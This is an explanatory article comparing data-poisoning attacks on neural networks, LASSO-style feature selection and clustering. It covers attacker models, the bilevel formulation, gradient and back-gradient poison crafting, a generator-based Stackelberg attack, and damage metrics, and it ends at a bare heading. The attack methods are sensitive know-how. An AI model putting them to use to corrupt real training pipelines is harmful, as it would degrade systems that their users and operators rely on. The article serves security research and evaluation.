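# Poisoning attacks on neural networks, feature selection and clustering compared

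## Training-set poisoning and the three kinds of learner

Training-set poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a learning algorithm produces. From a collection of examples, the training set, a learning algorithm may produce a classifier that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a short list of the measurements worth keeping, or a division of malware samples into families. Its users generally assume that the examples resemble the data the system will process in practice. An attacker who can add examples to the training set can break that assumption without touching the finished system. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose promotional emails go to its customers' spam folders because a competitor has sent those customers large amounts of spam containing the company's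 name. The filter, retrained on that mail, now treats the name as a sign of spam.

Attackers often have a chance to poison training data, because many systems gather it from sources that nobody vets. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that lets users confirm or reject its classifications. A user who keeps sending wrong feedback could gradually degrade the detector.

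Poisoning happens at an earlier stage than evasion. In evasion, the attacker alters only an input to the finished model, for instance by putting printed stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misreads it. In the poisoning attack in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the attacker corrupts the training data and leaves the test inputs untouched. Classifiers that retrain on whatever data they receive in use are natural targets for poisoning.

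Random label noise also corrupts a training set, and most large datasets contain some. Careless annotators can make mistakes anywhere, whereas a poisoner chooses each point for the harm it does. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) compared the two on PDF malware and found optimised poison much more damaging than randomly copied points with flipped labels. Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to poison. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about the theory of clustering stability, which deals with random variation and does not carry over directly to disturbances aimed at the algorithm.

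Poisoning attacks differ in their aims. An indiscriminate attack, which some papers call an availability attack, worsens the output as a whole. A targeted attack changes the output only for chosen inputs or features. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a yellow sticker, so the attacker has to alter both the training data and the later input. Attacks also differ in how they change the data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes label flipping, which changes only the labels, from clean-label poisoning, which does its damage by slightly changing the example while the label still looks correct to a human.

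### The three learners

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a classifier the last layer gives a score for each class. Training usually starts from random weights. The algorithm computes a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training examples, and then the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way:

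$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $D$ for the training data, $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Each example contributes to the gradient, so a poisoned example influences the weights. Many developers skip most of this training by downloading a network that someone else has trained and fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset, sometimes changing only the last layer. In that case, the earlier layers act as a fixed feature extractor, which converts each input into a list of numbers for the last layer to classify.

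Feature selection starts from the observation that many measured properties of an example are of little use. In the PDF experiments of Xiao and colleagues a feature is the number of times a given keyword occurs in a file, and there are 114 of them. Keeping fewer makes the classifier cheaper to run, easier to interpret and less likely to fit accidents of the training data. Filter methods rank features by a statistic, such as how much information a feature carries about the label, without training a classifier. Wrapper methods train a classifier on candidate subsets and keep the subset with the lowest error. Embedded methods choose features as a by-product of fitting a model. LASSO, a widely used embedded method, fits a linear function $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ by minimising

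$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k} |w_k|$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of large weights. The penalty on absolute values drives many weights to exactly zero, and the features that keep a nonzero weight are the selected ones. Ridge regression penalises squared weights instead, which shrinks them but rarely to zero, so the analyst keeps the features with the largest weights. The elastic net mixes both penalties.

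Clustering groups unlabelled points by similarity. The k-means algorithm requires the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Linkage algorithms build a hierarchy by starting with each point as its own cluster and merging the two closest clusters until one remains. The analyst then cuts the resulting tree at some height to obtain a grouping. Single linkage measures closeness by the distance between two clusters' nearest members, and complete linkage by the distance between their farthest members. Density-based algorithms find crowded regions separated by sparse ones. DBSCAN, the best known, defines a core point as one with at least a set number of neighbours within a set radius. Core points within that radius of each other share a cluster,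 other points within the radius of a core point join its cluster, and the algorithm marks the rest as noise.

### The attacker model

Much of the early work on all three learners comes from a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy and its collaborators, who consistently describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Their scheme builds on earlier work on security applications such as spam filters. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) calls it an integrity violation when spam gets through and an availability violation when legitimate mail is lost. Those definitions assume a good class and a bad class. Feature selection produces no classes, and clustering doesn't identify which points are malicious, so the Cagliari group restated both goals for each learner.

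| Learner | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, including a neural network | Malicious inputs pass as harmless while normal operation continues | The system stops being useful to legitimate users, for example because its error is too high |
| Feature selection | The chosen subset changes slightly, in a way that makes later evasion easier | The algorithm chooses the subset with the largest error on new data |
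| Clustering | Chosen points end up in a different cluster while the others stay nearly as they were | The grouping as a whole becomes as bad as possible |

Either violation may be targeted or indiscriminate. For problems with more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguished attackers who want a specific error, such as a handwritten 8 read as a 3, from those who want the 8 read as anything else. The scheme also includes privacy violations, in which the attacker learns about the system, its users or its data, but these have played little part in poisoning research. Xiao and colleagues described privacy attacks on machine learning as "very speculative" and included them only for completeness.

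An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and possibly its fitted parameters or starting values. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these. Few real attackers do, but the assumption gives the worst case that a security evaluation needs. An attacker with limited knowledge works from surrogates, which may be similar data gathered from the same kind of source if the training data is unavailable, or a substitute model for preparing the poison if the algorithm is unknown. For clustering, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues represent partial knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible systems, and the attacker maximises the expected damage. Perfect knowledge is the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on one system.

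An attacker's capability depends on how many points they control, what bounds those points must stay within, and who assigns the labels. Bounds matter because a single point with enormous feature values can distort many learners. Xiao and colleagues capped the count of each PDF keyword at 20, since an attacker could otherwise add keywords without limit, and rescaled the counts to lie between 0 and 1. In the clustering experiments, poisoning points must stay inside a box, such as the smallest one that contains all the data. Other bounds follow from the attacker's goals, such as the need for malware to still run after it is modified.

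Attackers often cannot control how their samples are labeled. Security firms collect malware with honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose, and anti-virus software may then label it, so an attacker must build samples that the software will label as desired. Nelson and colleagues assumed that every attack email is labeled as spam in the training set and that the attacker controls its body but not its header. Clustering uses no labels, so attackers do not face this difficulty there.

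The usual measure of how much an attacker controls is the poisoning fraction, the number of poisoned points divided by all points in the training set after the attack. Xiao and colleagues started with 300 files and added as many as 75 poisoned ones, for a maximum fraction of 75 out of 375, or 20%. Dividing by the original 300 would give 25%. The fraction ignores the size of each point, so it can understate how much data an attack needs. Nelson and colleagues sent emails that each contained a whole dictionary, and 204 of them, 2% of the messages, held more than six times as many words as the entire original dataset.

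### Why clustering has no test phase

An attacker can target a classifier while it trains or when it classifies new inputs. A clustering algorithm groups a batch of points, and that grouping is the end product, with no fitted model to apply to new cases. Biggio and colleagues observe that an attacker can therefore influence the result only by manipulating part of the data that the algorithm clusters.

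Evasion and poisoning therefore overlap in clustering. Disguising a new malware sample as a member of a familiar family would be evasion against a fixed classifier, but a clustering algorithm takes the sample as part of its input, so the sample can also shift the groups around it. Biggio and colleagues call such disguise obfuscation, treat it alongside poisoning, and require the attacker to disturb the other points as little as possible. Feature selection happens entirely during training, but the classifier that uses the selected features faces evasion later, and a poisoner may steer the selection towards features that are easy to fake.

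### The bilevel problem

An attacker who wants the most harmful poison faces an optimisation inside an optimisation. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison, $\Phi$ the set of all poison the attacker is able to produce, and $V$ a set of clean validation examples. For an indiscriminate attack the problem is

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; L\big(V, w^\star(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star(P) \in \arg\min_{w} \, \mathcal{L}(D \cup P, w)$$

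The attacker chooses the poison $P$ that maximizes the model's loss $L$ on clean examples after training on the clean data and the poison together. The poison affects this outer loss only through the trained weights $w^\star(P)$. An attacker with limited knowledge solves the same problem with surrogate data in place of $D$ and $V$.

A small change covers attacks that aim at particular errors. The attacker relabels the validation examples with the answers the model ought to give after the attack and minimises the loss on those labels. If most of the labels stay true and only a few change, the solution is a targeted attack. For feature selection, Xiao and colleagues use the selection criterion itself, error plus penalty, as the outer loss and leave the poison out of it. Clustering has no weights in general and no true labels, so the attacker maximises a distance between two groupings of the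 original points, the one without the poison and the one with it:

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; d\big(f(D), \, f_D(D \cup P)\big)$$

where $f$ is the clustering algorithm and $f_D$ means that the comparison covers only the original points.

In all these problems, the attacker can score a candidate directly only by training on it, so a blind search would need far too many training runs. For simpler models, the attacker can use implicit differentiation instead. At the end of training, the weights satisfy certain equations (for example, the gradient of the training loss is zero). If a poisoned point moves slightly, the weights must change so that the equations still hold, and from this the attacker can calculate how the validation loss will change. The calculation requires solving a system of linear equations that grows with the number of weights, so it is impractical for large neural networks. In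 clustering, points change groups in jumps, which often leaves no gradient to follow.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The earliest indiscriminate attacks in the survey by Cinà and colleagues date from 2006 and come from computer security. Nelson and colleagues later attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Training the filter on emails of dictionary words marked as spam raises the spam scores of ordinary words, and adding 101 such emails to 10,000 made the filter useless to most users. A narrower version used words from one expected message and kept that message out of the inbox 90% of the time when the attacker was well informed. In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned detectors of malicious network traffic. The attacks of this period were heuristics for particular applications and had no common mathematical formulation.

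Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, replaced the heuristics with a calculation of how moving a poisoning point changes the validation loss. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, allowing some violations but penalizing them. Only the points on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary. The attack copies a training point, flips the copy's label and moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the validation loss. It then updates the classifier and repeats the process until the loss barely increases. The steps must be small because the calculation holds only while the same points determine the boundary.

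Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested poisoning on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In their example runs, adding a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the flipped label alone caused. The poisoned 7 had visibly begun to straighten into a 1. The effect is large for one point in 101, but the training sets were tiny and the attacker knew them exactly, an assumption the researchers themselves called generally unrealistic. As they added more poisoned images, the error, averaged over random draws of the data, rose steadily, though it varied a good deal from run to run.

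Researchers then extended this approach to other learners. Dutrisac and Skillicorn had already shown that points placed between two clusters can merge them, and in 2013 Biggio, Pillai and colleagues described such attacks within the Cagliari framework and tested them on single-linkage clustering. In 2015 Xiao and colleagues applied the gradient method to LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues found a more efficient way to compute the gradient and used it to poison neural networks without a surrogate model. The survey dates targeted and backdoor poisoning to the same year, although the 2008 attack on a single expected email already fits the definition of targeted poisoning. Most research since then has concerned image classifiers, and much less has covered clustering and feature selection.

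## How the damage to a classifier, a feature subset and a clustering is measured

Researchers can score a poisoned classifier by counting its mistakes on a test set, which gives the right label for every example. Feature selection has no such reference answer, and several different subsets may be equally good, so researchers score a feature subset by its overlap with another subset. A clustering algorithm may number the same group 1 on one run and 2 on the next, so comparing each point's cluster number before and after an attack would reveal very little. Researchers instead score a clustering by which points share a group.

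Classification error might serve as a common measure of damage to classifiers and feature selection, and Xiao and colleagues reported it alongside the overlap. But LASSO and its relatives select features and set their weights in a single fit to the poisoned data, so a higher error may come from either. Training a new classifier on clean data, using only the features selected under poisoning, would isolate the harm from the selection.

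### Classifiers and neural networks

For an indiscriminate attack the usual measure is test error, the share of clean examples, kept out of training, that the poisoned model misclassifies. It estimates what Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, call the population risk, the probability that the model mislabels a fresh example from the same source:

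$$\text{Risk}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,]$$

The damage is the difference between this error and the error of the same learner trained without the poison.

A targeted attack can succeed completely and barely change the test error. If the attacker wants a network to misclassify one image in a test set of 10,000, success raises the error by 0.01 percentage points. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For attacks on single images, researchers repeat the attack with many targets and count the successes. For a backdoor, they add the trigger to test inputs and count how many the network assigns to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the poisoned network classifies correctly.

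Neither number is enough alone, since a network that assigned every input to the attacker's class would have a success rate of 100% and be useless. The success rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's class. With ten equally common classes, including them would give a flawless network without a backdoor a success rate of 10%. An unpoisoned network should also be tested on the same triggered inputs, because a large trigger can hide part of an object and cause mistakes even without a backdoor.

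### Feature subsets

The stability index dates from 2007, when Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed it for comparing repeated runs of a selection procedure on ordinary data. Take two subsets of $k$ features each, chosen from $d$, that have $r$ features in common. If the second subset were random, each of its $k$ features would have a chance of $k/d$ of being in the first, so the expected overlap is $k^2/d$. The index subtracts this from the actual overlap and divides by the largest possible excess:

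$$I = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 PDF keywords with the largest weights before poisoning, out of 114, with the 30 largest afterward. Two sets of 30 chosen at random would share $900/114$, or about 7.9, keywords on average.

| Shared features, of 30 | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | (3,420 − 900) / 2,520 | 1 |
| 29 | (3,306 − 900) / 2,520 | 0.95 |
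| 15 | (1,710 − 900) / 2,520 | 0.32 |
| 8 | (912 − 900) / 2,520 | 0.005 |
| 0 | (0 − 900) / 2,520 | −0.36 |

The correction for chance matters most for large subsets. Two random choices of 100 features out of 114 would share about 88 of them, which looks like strong agreement. The correction also gives the same proportion of shared features different scores at different subset sizes. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their comparison with the top 50 features, an overlap of one half gave a score of 0.11 instead of 0.32. The lowest possible score also varies with subset size, and it is −1 only when $k$ is exactly half of $d$ and the subsets share no features.

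An index near zero shows that the poisoned subset resembles the clean one no more than a random subset would. Xiao and colleagues took such values as evidence that the attacker "can almost arbitrarily control feature selection". The index does not establish control, because an attacker might disrupt the selection without being able to choose which features replace the old ones. Showing control requires naming a feature and testing whether the attacker can get it selected or removed.

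Deng and colleagues supply the vocabulary for this. They write $\text{Supp}(w)$ for the set of features with nonzero weight. Let $w$ be the correct model and $w'$ the one learnt from poisoned data:

- **Feature adding** succeeds if $\text{Supp}(w')$ contains a feature that $\text{Supp}(w)$ lacks.
- **Feature removal** succeeds if $\text{Supp}(w)$ contains a feature that $\text{Supp}(w')$ lacks.
- **Feature flipping** succeeds if either happens, so that the two sets differ at all.

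Each has a targeted version in which the attacker picks the feature in advance. In practice nobody knows the correct features, so Deng and colleagues score attacks against the subset learnt from clean data. Their proofs use data on which LASSO recovers the correct features, so there the two subsets are the same. They measure an attack by its probability of success, or by the number of poisoned rows needed to add a feature. Their standard is much stricter on the learner than the stability index is. Swapping one keyword out of 30 counts as a complete success at flipping, but lowers the index only to 0.95.

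Features can be added and removed independently only when the size of the subset can change. If the analyst always keeps the top 30, every feature that enters pushes another one out. LASSO normally keeps every feature with a nonzero weight, so the size can vary. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) point out in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that Kuncheva's index is undefined in that case. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by ranking features by absolute weight and cutting the list at 30 or 50. This method stops making sense if LASSO keeps fewer features than the cutoff, because the remaining places go to features tied at zero.

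### Clusterings

To compare two clusterings without relying on the cluster numbers, Biggio and colleagues compare pairs of points. They write a clustering as a matrix $Y$ with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, and put a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product $YY^\top$ then has a row and a column for each point, and an entry of 1 wherever two points share a cluster. The distance between the clean clustering $Y$ and the poisoned one $Y'$ is

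$$d(Y, Y') = \lVert YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top \rVert_F$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Both matrices cover only the original points.

Suppose an attack merges two clusters of three points each. Before the attack, $YY^\top$ has two blocks of nine ones, 18 in all, and afterwards all 36 entries are 1. So 18 entries change, and the distance is $\sqrt{18}$, about 4.24. The attack brings together nine pairs of points, because each of the three points in one cluster joins each of the three in the other. The matrix records every pair twice, once in each order, so the number of pairs is half the squared distance.

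*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) mistakenly describes the unsquared distance as a count of pairs. The paper reports an attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour. On one set of 329 samples the distance reached 250, which the paper interprets as 250 changed pairs. If the reported values follow the formula, the squared distance is 62,500 and the attack changed 31,250 of the 53,956 possible pairs, or 58%.

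Large clusters dominate this distance. Merging two clusters of 100 points changes 10,000 pairs, while merging two clusters of five changes 25, even if the small clusters are the new malware families that an analyst most wants to find. The distance is also the same whether clusters are merged or split, so splitting the six-point cluster back into two halves would again give $\sqrt{18}$.

Biggio and colleagues added two measures for this reason. Split is the largest number of final clusters over which any one original cluster is spread. Merge is the largest number of original clusters with points in any one final cluster. Both equal 1 when nothing has changed. A single shared point counts, so one stray sample can raise Split from 1 to 2. The published results seem not to follow these definitions. For handwritten digits, the 2013 paper gives an average Merge of 1.02 over five runs, with a standard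 deviation of 0.00. Five whole numbers cannot average 1.02, so the figures are probably averages over clusters, which would make them lower than the maxima the definitions call for.

When the true groups are known, the F-measure compares the clustering with them. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of samples from family $i$ in cluster $j$, out of $n$ samples. Precision and recall are

$$\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i c_{ij}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}$$

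and the F-measure is $2\pi\rho/(\pi+\rho)$. Precision falls when clusters mix families, and recall falls when families scatter over clusters. Even a useless clustering keeps a fair score. The newer malware collection in the Malheur study had 657 samples from five families, the largest with 150. Lumping them all together would give a precision of 0.23, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.37.

The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as the stability index does for features. Let $N$ be the number of pairs of points that share a cluster in both clusterings. Let $E$ be the expected value of $N$ if the points were shuffled at random with cluster sizes fixed, and $M$ the average of the two clusterings' numbers of same-cluster pairs. The index is $(N-E)/(M-E)$, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

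Even with only six points, which attack did the most harm can depend on the measure used. In this table, the two original clusters of three points each match the true families.

| Result of the attack | Pairs changed | Distance | Split | Merge | F-measure | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clusters merge | 9 | 4.24 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One point moves to the other cluster | 5 | 3.16 | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
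| Every point ends up alone | 6 | 3.46 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The merger scores worst on the distance, the scattering scores worst on the F-measure, and the two score the same on the adjusted Rand index. An attacker who optimises one measure will tend to produce the damage which that measure weights most heavily. On Malheur, though, the choice of measure made little difference. Attacks that maximised the distance did about as well as one that minimised the F-measure directly, although the distance uses no family labels.

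A disguise attack needs a different score. Biggio and colleagues define the attacker's desired clustering, with the disguised samples in their chosen cluster and everything else as before, and measure its distance from the actual result. Here the measurement includes the attacker's samples, and a smaller distance means a more successful attack.

### Changes that no attacker caused

Some selection procedures give a different subset every time they run. Kuncheva studied one that starts with no features and, at each step, adds the feature that gives a classifier the highest accuracy on part of the data. Those accuracy estimates are noisy, and one different choice early on can change the choices that follow. On a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, the subsets from ten runs agreed more closely when she averaged each estimate over 100 random splits of the data instead of 10.

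A low stability index after poisoning is hard to interpret without knowing how much two clean subsets would differ. If clean subsets from resampled data score 0.45 against each other, a poisoned subset that scores 0.40 is hardly evidence of an attack. Nogueira and colleagues recommend using bootstrap samples, which are new datasets drawn at random with replacement from the original. They also recommend their own stability measure, which allows the subset size to vary and comes with confidence intervals. They found at least 15 other measures in the literature, none of which met all five of their requirements. With so many measures available, researchers may come to favour the one that makes their algorithm look best.

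Xiao and colleagues reported how their attack compared with random label flips on classification error, but not on the stability index. Their results therefore don't show how much of the drop in stability was due to careful optimisation and how much any mislabelled points would have caused.

### Features that can replace each other

When two PDF keywords nearly always occur together, LASSO may keep either one, and a tiny change in the data can change which one it keeps. If poisoning replaced all 30 selected keywords with near-copies, the stability index would fall to −0.36, but the classifier might work as well as before. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared an ordinary stability measure with several that account for similar features, on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. The adjusted measures differed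 strongly from the ordinary one.

Whether such a swap counts as damage depends on what the features are for. It does no harm to a malware filter. But Deng and colleagues imagine a drug company that poisons medical data so that an irrelevant factor appears to contribute to a disease, which would help the company advertise a medicine. Researchers reading the list of selected features would be misled even if the model's predictions stayed as accurate as before. Reporting the stability index with the test error, as Xiao and colleagues did, at least lets readers tell the two situations apart.

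### Clusterings without a true answer

The clustering distance measures change from the clean result, which may itself be poor or arbitrary. A poisoned point could in principle improve the clustering and still count as damage. For their 2013 malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues chose the reference clustering with the Davies-Bouldin index, which gives better scores to compact, well-separated clusters, and got about nine clusters. Another reasonable criterion might have produced a different reference, and therefore a different distance for the same attack. With k-means, the clean result can also change with the starting positions of the centres, so clean results need to be compared with each other, as in feature selection.

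The usefulness of labels depends on how reliable they are. The family labels in the newer Malheur data come from a commercial antivirus scanner. Two of the five families, containing 249 of the 657 samples, have "Generic" in their names. These look like catch-all categories, so a clustering that divided them sensibly would have lower recall.

The choice of where to cut the cluster tree affects the results even more. In the 2013 experiments, after each poisoned point was added, the algorithm used whichever cut brought the grouping closest to the clean one. No real system could do this, because it would have to know the clean grouping. Biggio and colleagues chose this rule to favour the defender, so that they would measure the smallest distance the same poison could cause under any allowed cut.

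The rule also changes the kind of damage. Single linkage with a fixed cutoff puts two points together whenever a chain of points connects them with no gap longer than the cutoff. Extra points can create new chains but never break an old one, so poisoning can only merge the original clusters. With the favourable rule, the algorithm can cut the tree lower after a merger, which separates the merged clusters but breaks up others, so the number of clusters rose under attack in 2013. In the Malheur experiments, Biggio and colleagues fixed the cutoff beforehand at the value that gave the best F-measure on a separate half of the data, and the number of clusters fell.

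## Poisoning a neural network to lower its overall accuracy

For simple models, implicit differentiation gives the exact rate at which the validation loss changes as a poisoned point moves. The assumptions behind that calculation do not hold for neural networks, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

### The effect of moving one point

Implicit differentiation works best when the training loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl. Any weights at which the gradient is zero then minimize the loss.

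Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $wx$, with a single weight $w$, and training minimises half the sum of the squared errors. The clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ lie on the line with slope 1. An attacker adds the point $(2,-2)$. The best slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, so the poison lowers it from 1 to

$$w = \frac{1+4-4}{1+4+4} = \frac{1}{9}$$

To find out which way to move the poison, call its horizontal position $u$ and keep its label at −2. At the best slope the gradient of the training loss is zero:

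$$(5+u^2)\,w - (5-2u) = 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $u$ gives

$$(5+u^2)\,\frac{dw}{du} + 2uw + 2 = 0$$

With $u=2$ and $w=1/9$ this becomes $9\,dw/du + 22/9 = 0$, so $dw/du = -22/81$, or about −0.27. Moving the poison from 2 to 2.1 should therefore lower the slope by about 0.027. When we refit the model, the slope falls by 0.026.

The attacker wants to raise the validation loss. If the two clean points also serve as the validation set, that loss is $\tfrac{5}{2}(w-1)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $5(w-1) = -40/9$. Multiplying this by −22/81, the derivative of $w$ with respect to the poison's position, gives about 1.21. This is positive, so moving the poison to the right increases the loss. Repeated small steps carry it to about 5.85, where the model's slope $w$ is −0.17. Beyond that point, the loss begins to fall.

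The same reasoning works for any number of weights. With $x_p$ for the poisoned point, $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss and $L$ for the validation loss, the gradient that the attacker follows is

$$\nabla_{x_p} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

In the example, the three factors are 22/9, 1/9 and −40/9. The second, 1/9, is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

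### What goes wrong with networks

A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked an image network with more than 450,000 weights, whose Hessian would have over 200 billion entries. An attacker can avoid constructing this matrix because the formula uses only the product of its inverse with one vector, which an iterative solver can find from a series of gradient calculations.

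This saves memory, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Developers usually stop training a network earlier, so the equation that the attacker differentiates doesn't quite hold. A network's loss also has many low points, and which one training reaches can depend on the random starting weights, so there is no single best set of weights whose movement the attacker could follow.

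Back-gradient optimisation, the method that Muñoz-González and colleagues used, treats training as a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiates through those steps, so it doesn't need to assume that training has reached an optimum. In the one-weight example, training starts from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1. The slope after each of the first three steps is 0.1, 0.11 and 0.111, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is −0.2, −0.26 and −0.27, so three steps already give nearly the exact answer.

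To trace how the poison affects a network's validation loss, one could store the weights after every training step, but that takes too much memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead started from the final weights and worked backward. At each step, they added the poison's effect on that update to a running total, calculated how the validation loss depended on the previous weights, and then undid the update to recover those weights. This avoids storing the whole sequence of weights, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

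Undoing an update can be unreliable. Muñoz-González and colleagues treated gradient descent with a fixed step size as reversible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) object in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even simple forms of gradient descent are not reversible, and that reversal causes numerical precision problems.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to poisoning in 2017, estimate how a network's weights would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the network. The estimate is the negative inverse Hessian multiplied by the gradient of the loss on that example. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) explains that an attacker can use it to find the training samples whose alteration would do the most harm.

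The estimate is accurate for small changes and poor for large ones. In the example, the clean fit has a Hessian of 5 and the poison has a gradient of 8, so the estimated change in slope is −1.6, but the true change is −0.89. With 1,000 copies of each clean point, the estimate is within a tenth of a percent of the true change, but the slope hardly moves. Koh and Liang also avoided the difficulties of a full network. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, they kept the earlier layers fixed and attacked only a logistic classifier that used the features from the next-to-last layer, which makes the problem convex again.

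### The experiments of 2017

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested small networks with a single hidden layer of ten units. One dataset recorded which of 54 words appeared in each of 4,601 emails. The other contained 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs. Each run added up to 20 poisoned examples to 100 clean ones, so at most 17% of the training data was poisoned. The attacker knew the training data and the algorithm.

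On the emails, the network's error rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for two linear classifiers when the attacker controlled about 15% of the data. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. A larger experiment on the ten handwritten digits almost doubled the error with less than 6% of the data poisoned, but it used logistic regression, a linear classifier, so the result isn't evidence about networks.

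The only test on a deep network was small. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on 1,000 pictures of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and added ten poisoned images, just under 1% of the total. The network's error barely rose, while the same attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient "at least in this simple case" and called for a proper evaluation.

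### Making many poisons at once

Back-gradient optimisation adjusts one poisoned point at a time, which is impractical when an attack needs a thousand of them. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) presented a faster method that treats the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and the other player responds.

The algorithm alternates between the two players. By default, the attacker takes one step to increase the validation loss, then the defender trains the network for 20 ordinary steps. The attacker's step uses the formula from implicit differentiation, but with the network's current weights in place of fully trained ones.

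The attacker also uses a second network, a generator, which takes a training image and its label and produces an altered image. The algorithm adjusts the generator's weights rather than the images themselves, so one update changes every poisoned image together, and adding more images to the attack doesn't lengthen the running time. Before the attack, the researchers trained the generator to reproduce its input so that its images would stay close to real ones. The labels don't change, which makes this a clean-label attack.

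Lu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They set aside 30% of the training images for validation, which left 42,000 clean training images for MNIST and 35,000 for CIFAR-10. They then added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, so 2.9% of the training set was poisoned, and retrained each model from scratch.

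| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost to label flips | Points lost to back-gradient | Points lost to Stackelberg method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

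Back-gradient optimisation did almost as well as the Stackelberg method against logistic regression, but it hardly affected the convolutional network on MNIST, where it ran for 2,153 hours compared with 75 for the Stackelberg method. Flipping labels also had little effect on MNIST. The two neural networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones.

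Part of the difference from the 2017 results comes from the amount of clean data. Lu and colleagues repeated two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes, always adding three poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The attacks became weaker as the training sets grew. An experiment with 100 training examples can therefore overstate the damage that the same fraction of poisoned data would do in a training set of realistic size.

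### Which weights an attacker can reach

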